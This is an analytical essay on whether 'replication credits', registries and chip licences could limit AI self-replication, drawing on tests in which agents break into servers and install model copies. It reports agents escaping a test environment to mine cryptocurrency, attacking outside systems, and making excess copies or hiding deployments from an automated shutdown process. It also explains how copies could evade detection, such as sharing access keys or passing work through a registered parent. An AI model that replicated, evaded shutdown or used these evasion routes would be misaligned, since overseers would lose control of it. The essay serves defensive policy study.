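A laboratory has the firmest control if it keeps a model's weights to itself, because every copy then has to send its requests to the laboratory's servers. In the tests by Air and colleagues, models from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't copy their own weights and installed an open-weight model instead. But a laboratory sees access keys, and two agents that share a key look like one busy customer. Researchers at Anthropic also warn that future replicators may be good at stealing such keys, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*

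Payment firms have long checked their customers' identities. These checks were a serious obstacle for AI agents in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025. The tasks cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the leading models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating cloud companies' websites, but worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

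That result is now mostly of historical interest, because models have improved a lot since. An identity check also shows only who is paying. A person who rents ten servers for ten copies of an agent can pass it honestly, and an agent might pay someone to open an account for it.

Some agents may not need a payment firm. The self-funding servers described earlier pay in Bitcoin. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 report by scientists linked to Alibaba that an experimental agent escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Anthropic's researchers also consider a model that scams people out of prepaid computing time, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

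Some hosts would probably run a copy without a credit. A host that demands credits turns away customers, and a competitor that doesn't can take them. A law could make every host in one country demand credits, but an agent can rent a server in another country just as easily. The agent doesn't need many permissive hosts either, since one company with 10,000 unused machines has room for 10,000 copies.

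### Telling a copy from an ordinary customer

To refuse copies without credit, a host has to recognize them. Air and colleagues list some signs of a replicating agent, including large file transfers, unusual chip use and newly started model servers. But companies that work with AI produce all of these signs every day. The agents in the tests also set up their copies in different ways, so the host can't look for one fixed pattern.

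Comparing a new program with its parent is an unreliable way to detect replication. If an Anthropic model installs an open-weight model, the two models' weights have nothing in common. Matching weights also prove little, because thousands of unrelated customers may be running the same open-weight model.

It is also unclear what a host should count when it charges credits. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe an experiment at Anthropic that joined 15 cheap Android TV boxes into a network running a single model of 26 billion parameters. *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, adds that each box handled only two of the model's layers. A rule that charges one credit per machine would charge this agent 15, while a rule that charges only machines holding a complete model would charge it nothing. Conversely, a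 single model on a powerful server can serve many agents at once, each with its own instructions and memory.

A host can avoid some of these problems by asking every customer for a permit before starting any AI agent, whether or not it looks like a copy. The host then only has to detect agents, not copies. This burdens honest customers, who would all need permits, and the host would still depend on customers to admit that their program is an agent.

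### Registering every child

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Natasha Blycha and six colleagues propose in *Law at the Speed of AI*, puts a similar check on an agent's transactions. Each AI agent has an entry in an independent registry, which links it to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. When an agent copies itself, the copy gets a child entry and permissions that can't exceed a ceiling. The whole collection of agents has further ceilings, and revoking the collection's authority applies to every copy.

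Suppose A registers its child B but not its child C. A government department that admits only registered agents will deal with B but not C. C can't reach the department through A, because A's legal interlock relays nothing for an unregistered copy.

But C can still run. It could do the work and hand the result to A, which would submit it as its own. The department would see one registered agent that had become unusually productive. The ceilings on A's transactions would still apply, so AULA could limit what the lineage does in regulated settings without limiting how many copies do the work.

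A child entry is also not yet a replication credit, because the scheme doesn't limit how many entries a lineage may ever have. The ceilings for the whole collection would be a natural place to add one. If A's lineage could register only 8 children in total, and the registry never reused a dead child's place, each entry would use up one credit.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that agents created before registration becomes compulsory have no record of who made them, and that nobody can trace their copies back to them. The longer a country waits to require registration, the smaller the share of agents it can govern. AULA is so far only a design, and a simulation comparing ways of controlling copies is still to come.

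### Licences that chips enforce

AULA also provides for hardware checks on devices that have the necessary parts. In 2024, James Petrie described a similar check for AI chips, called offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Petrie argued that existing chips such as the H100 probably have the security features this needs, so the manufacturer could add the check by updating the chip's built-in software. The design was meant to prevent unregulated training of dangerous models, not to count copies.

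A stricter, metered licence would allow a fixed amount of computing. The chip would track its use and stop when it reached the limit. The main advantage for controlling replication is that the check runs below the operating system, so an intruder who takes over a server and disables its owner's software may still be unable to disable the check.

However, a chip that meters computing doesn't count copies. Suppose one agent normally keeps one chip busy, and the issuer licenses 8 chips for 30 days. A could run 8 agents at full speed, 16 at half speed or 80 at a tenth. The licence limits total computing, so the number of copies it can support depends on how little computing each one can run on.

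A chip could instead require a replication credit each time somebody loads a model into its memory. Loading a model is closer to creating a new agent, but an honest operator would lose a credit whenever a server restarted, unless the chip could recognise the old agent. This check would also miss additional agents that share a model already in memory.

Licences don't cover chips already in use that can't or don't receive the update. They also don't cover household devices, which have too little computing power to interest a regulator. Zhou and Freeman's TV boxes cost about $55 each. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate that two million hijacked devices of this kind could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, though their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100s. An issuer that wanted to limit copies could not ignore these devices, even though a regulator concerned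 with computing power might reasonably do so.

### Taking machines without asking

All these verifiers control what they sell or operate. A replicator that can break into machines may never become their customer, so the most important condition to test is that it cannot get the input any other way.

#### Palisade's tests on weak servers

Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade gave each agent a single instruction to break into a particular server and install a working AI model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new model answered requests. The rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused.

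| Model | Released | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

Refusals greatly reduce some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40.

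These closed models installed the weights of an open-weight model. The open-weight models copied themselves, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, the same model spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, then Finland, then India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy started the next attack without human help, and the researchers stopped the chain after three copies.

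The servers were easy targets. Each had a single deliberate weakness, none of the defences a company would normally add, and chips powerful enough to run the model. The instruction also named the target. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle for a real replicator, but they did not test this. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months of model releases is therefore good evidence that agents have learned to install copies on machines they can break into, but weaker evidence about how many such machines they would find.

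Agents can sometimes reach real systems, though. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the models attacked outside systems as if these were part of the exercise. They broke into systems rather than replicating, but the incident shows that a route past the gatekeeper can exist without anyone knowing about it.

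#### Anthropic's tests on household devices

Besides running a model on 15 TV boxes, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could set up AI software on hardware it had not seen before. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of device. They then released agents into an isolated network of eight machines. An agent running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

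The spreading test overstated the agents' ability to spread. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers left an entry point on the emulated devices without a password and describe their results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 also installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself. Michael Bailey, who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices), says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the break-in was trivial and that "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*.

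A replicator on such devices would also be slow. The TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), parts of the replication process could take days, and the experiments did not show spread through commercial data centres.

These tests show that agents can break into at least some machines and install working models there, though none shows a replicator surviving on the open internet. An agent that breaks in can ignore replication credits, and the owner's software for checking them doesn't help once the agent controls the machine. A machine that an agent may seize therefore enforces the rule only if the check survives the break-in, for example because it is built into the chip.

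### If half the hosts enforce the rule

Defenders of credits can reply that a replicator still grows more slowly if some machines refuse it. Suppose an agent without credits picks machines at random and doubles its numbers every 3 days when nobody enforces the rule, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days. Now suppose half of the machines it tries refuse to run it, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.

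Half of its attempts now fail, so its growth rate halves and its doubling time becomes 6 days. After 30 days, one agent has become 2^5 = 32 agents instead of 2^10 = 1,024. If a share s of machines enforces the rule, the doubling time is

3 / (1 − s) days

which gives 15 days for 80% and 30 days for 90%. The population still grows unless every machine enforces the rule, but people have more time to find the copies and switch them off.

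Internet providers offer a rough guide to how fast that might go. After the Mirai botnet hijacked large numbers of household devices in 2016, quarantining infected customers cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% without notifying customers, according to NDTV. If a constant fraction of infections disappears each day, these figures correspond to removal rates of about 18% and 10% a day. A population that doubles every 3 days grows by about 23% a day in the same continuous terms, and one that doubles every 6 days by about 12%. Growth minus removal gives these results:

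| Removal | Nobody enforces the rule | Half of machines enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 3 days | Doubles every 6 days |
| 74% in 14 days | Doubles every 5 days | Doubles every 36 days |
| 92% in 14 days | Doubles every 14 days | Halves every 11 days |

Here, neither enforcement by half the machines nor the faster removal is enough alone, but together they make the population shrink. In general it shrinks if

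(1 − s) · g < r

where g is the growth rate without enforcement and r is the removal rate.

The example may make defence look easier than it would be against an AI replicator. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but an AI replicator might be harder to remove. More importantly, the agent may learn which machines to avoid. According to 华尔街见闻, inheriting notes from earlier attempts raised agents' success at installing models on unfamiliar hardware from 45% to as much as 84% in Anthropic's experiments. Notes about which hosts require credits would presumably be easier to write.

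If the agent could recognise enforcing machines immediately, it would again double every 3 days until it ran out of machines that don't enforce the rule. With a million machines in reach and half of them enforcing, that would take about 57 days and produce about 500,000 copies. Partial enforcement would then only halve the maximum population.

A host's permit check also has to work every time, because an uncredited agent can keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) in an isolated test network. Its individual attacks often failed, but active copies kept returning to difficult targets until one succeeded. If a permit check wrongly accepts one attempt in 100, and the attempts are independent, an uncredited agent has about a 50% chance of getting in within 69 attempts.

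### Agents that copy more than they need

Many agents will exceed a limit without trying to escape. Air and colleagues cite AISI, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. An agent may make too many copies because it misjudges a task or takes an instruction too loosely. Credits can restrain such an agent if it orders its copies through the proper system.

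Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, measured this kind of excess. They gave each of 21 agents control over a service on a cluster, a group of computers run by Kubernetes. Kubernetes starts and stops programs on request. As the number of users rose, the agent had to keep the service fast. Nobody told it to replicate, but it could solve the problem by starting more copies of itself. They ran ten trials per agent and recorded how often it started more copies than the task needed.

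*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the same laboratory, reports a harsher test. The agent's task was to keep its service available while an automatic process repeatedly shut down its copies. The two tests used models of a similar age, including several of the same models.

| Model | Trials with excess copies, rising load | Trials with excess copies, repeated shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
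| Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32b, without reasoning | 100% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

The order of the models nearly reverses between the tests, so an operator who chose Claude Sonnet 4 for its restraint under load would not have seen the same restraint once the shutdowns began. Each model had only ten trials, so 10% means a single trial, and newer models may behave differently. Still, it would be unwise to rely on an agent's good record instead of an outside limit.

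Telling the agents not to use the cluster's resources helped with only some of them. The share of trials with excess copies fell from 60% to 0% for o4-mini, but only from 100% to 70% for Qwen3-32b without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 never made more copies than the task needed, but it still made copies in all ten trials under this instruction.

A credit check in Kubernetes would have been more reliable, because the agents had to request every copy from Kubernetes. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the load problem in every trial with 20 copies in total, so two per trial were enough. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct made 66 copies. With a grant of 2 credits per trial, it could still have finished the task each time, but Kubernetes would have refused the other 46 copies.

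The limit would have to cover the whole cluster. In the shutdown test, the correct solution was to set up a new deployment, a separately managed group of copies, where the automatic process wouldn't find it. A limit on the original deployment wouldn't have counted any copies in the new one. Kubernetes can already cap how many programs an account runs at once, but this cap, like similar ones in the AI Replication Sandbox and ReplicaTEE, doesn't limit the total number of copies created over time.

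These tests provide little evidence about an agent that would break into the cluster's control software to avoid the limit. Their standard for replication is also lower than Palisade's. Closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4 can't have copied their own weights, so their new copies were presumably extra programs that called the same model remotely. Such copies are enough to overload a cluster and run up a bill, and they are the kind that a cloud host can most easily charge for.

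### A missing permit as evidence

Credits may also make it easier to spot the copies they fail to prevent. An investigator who finds a model running on a company's server now has to work out whether it belongs there, which is hard because a replicator's activity looks much like ordinary work. If every authorised agent has a permit, the investigator can ask to see it and look into any agent without one, even if that agent has done nothing suspicious.

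Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that registration would let a government department distinguish its own agents' acts from those of unregistered copies.

This works only if permits are common. If most honest agents lack one, a missing permit is weak evidence of wrongdoing, and investigators would waste time on harmless programs. Someone also has to look at the machine. The owner of a hijacked TV box is unlikely to check which programs are running on it, and even companies are slow to detect intrusions. According to Air and colleagues, the median company takes 10 days, while a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to install.
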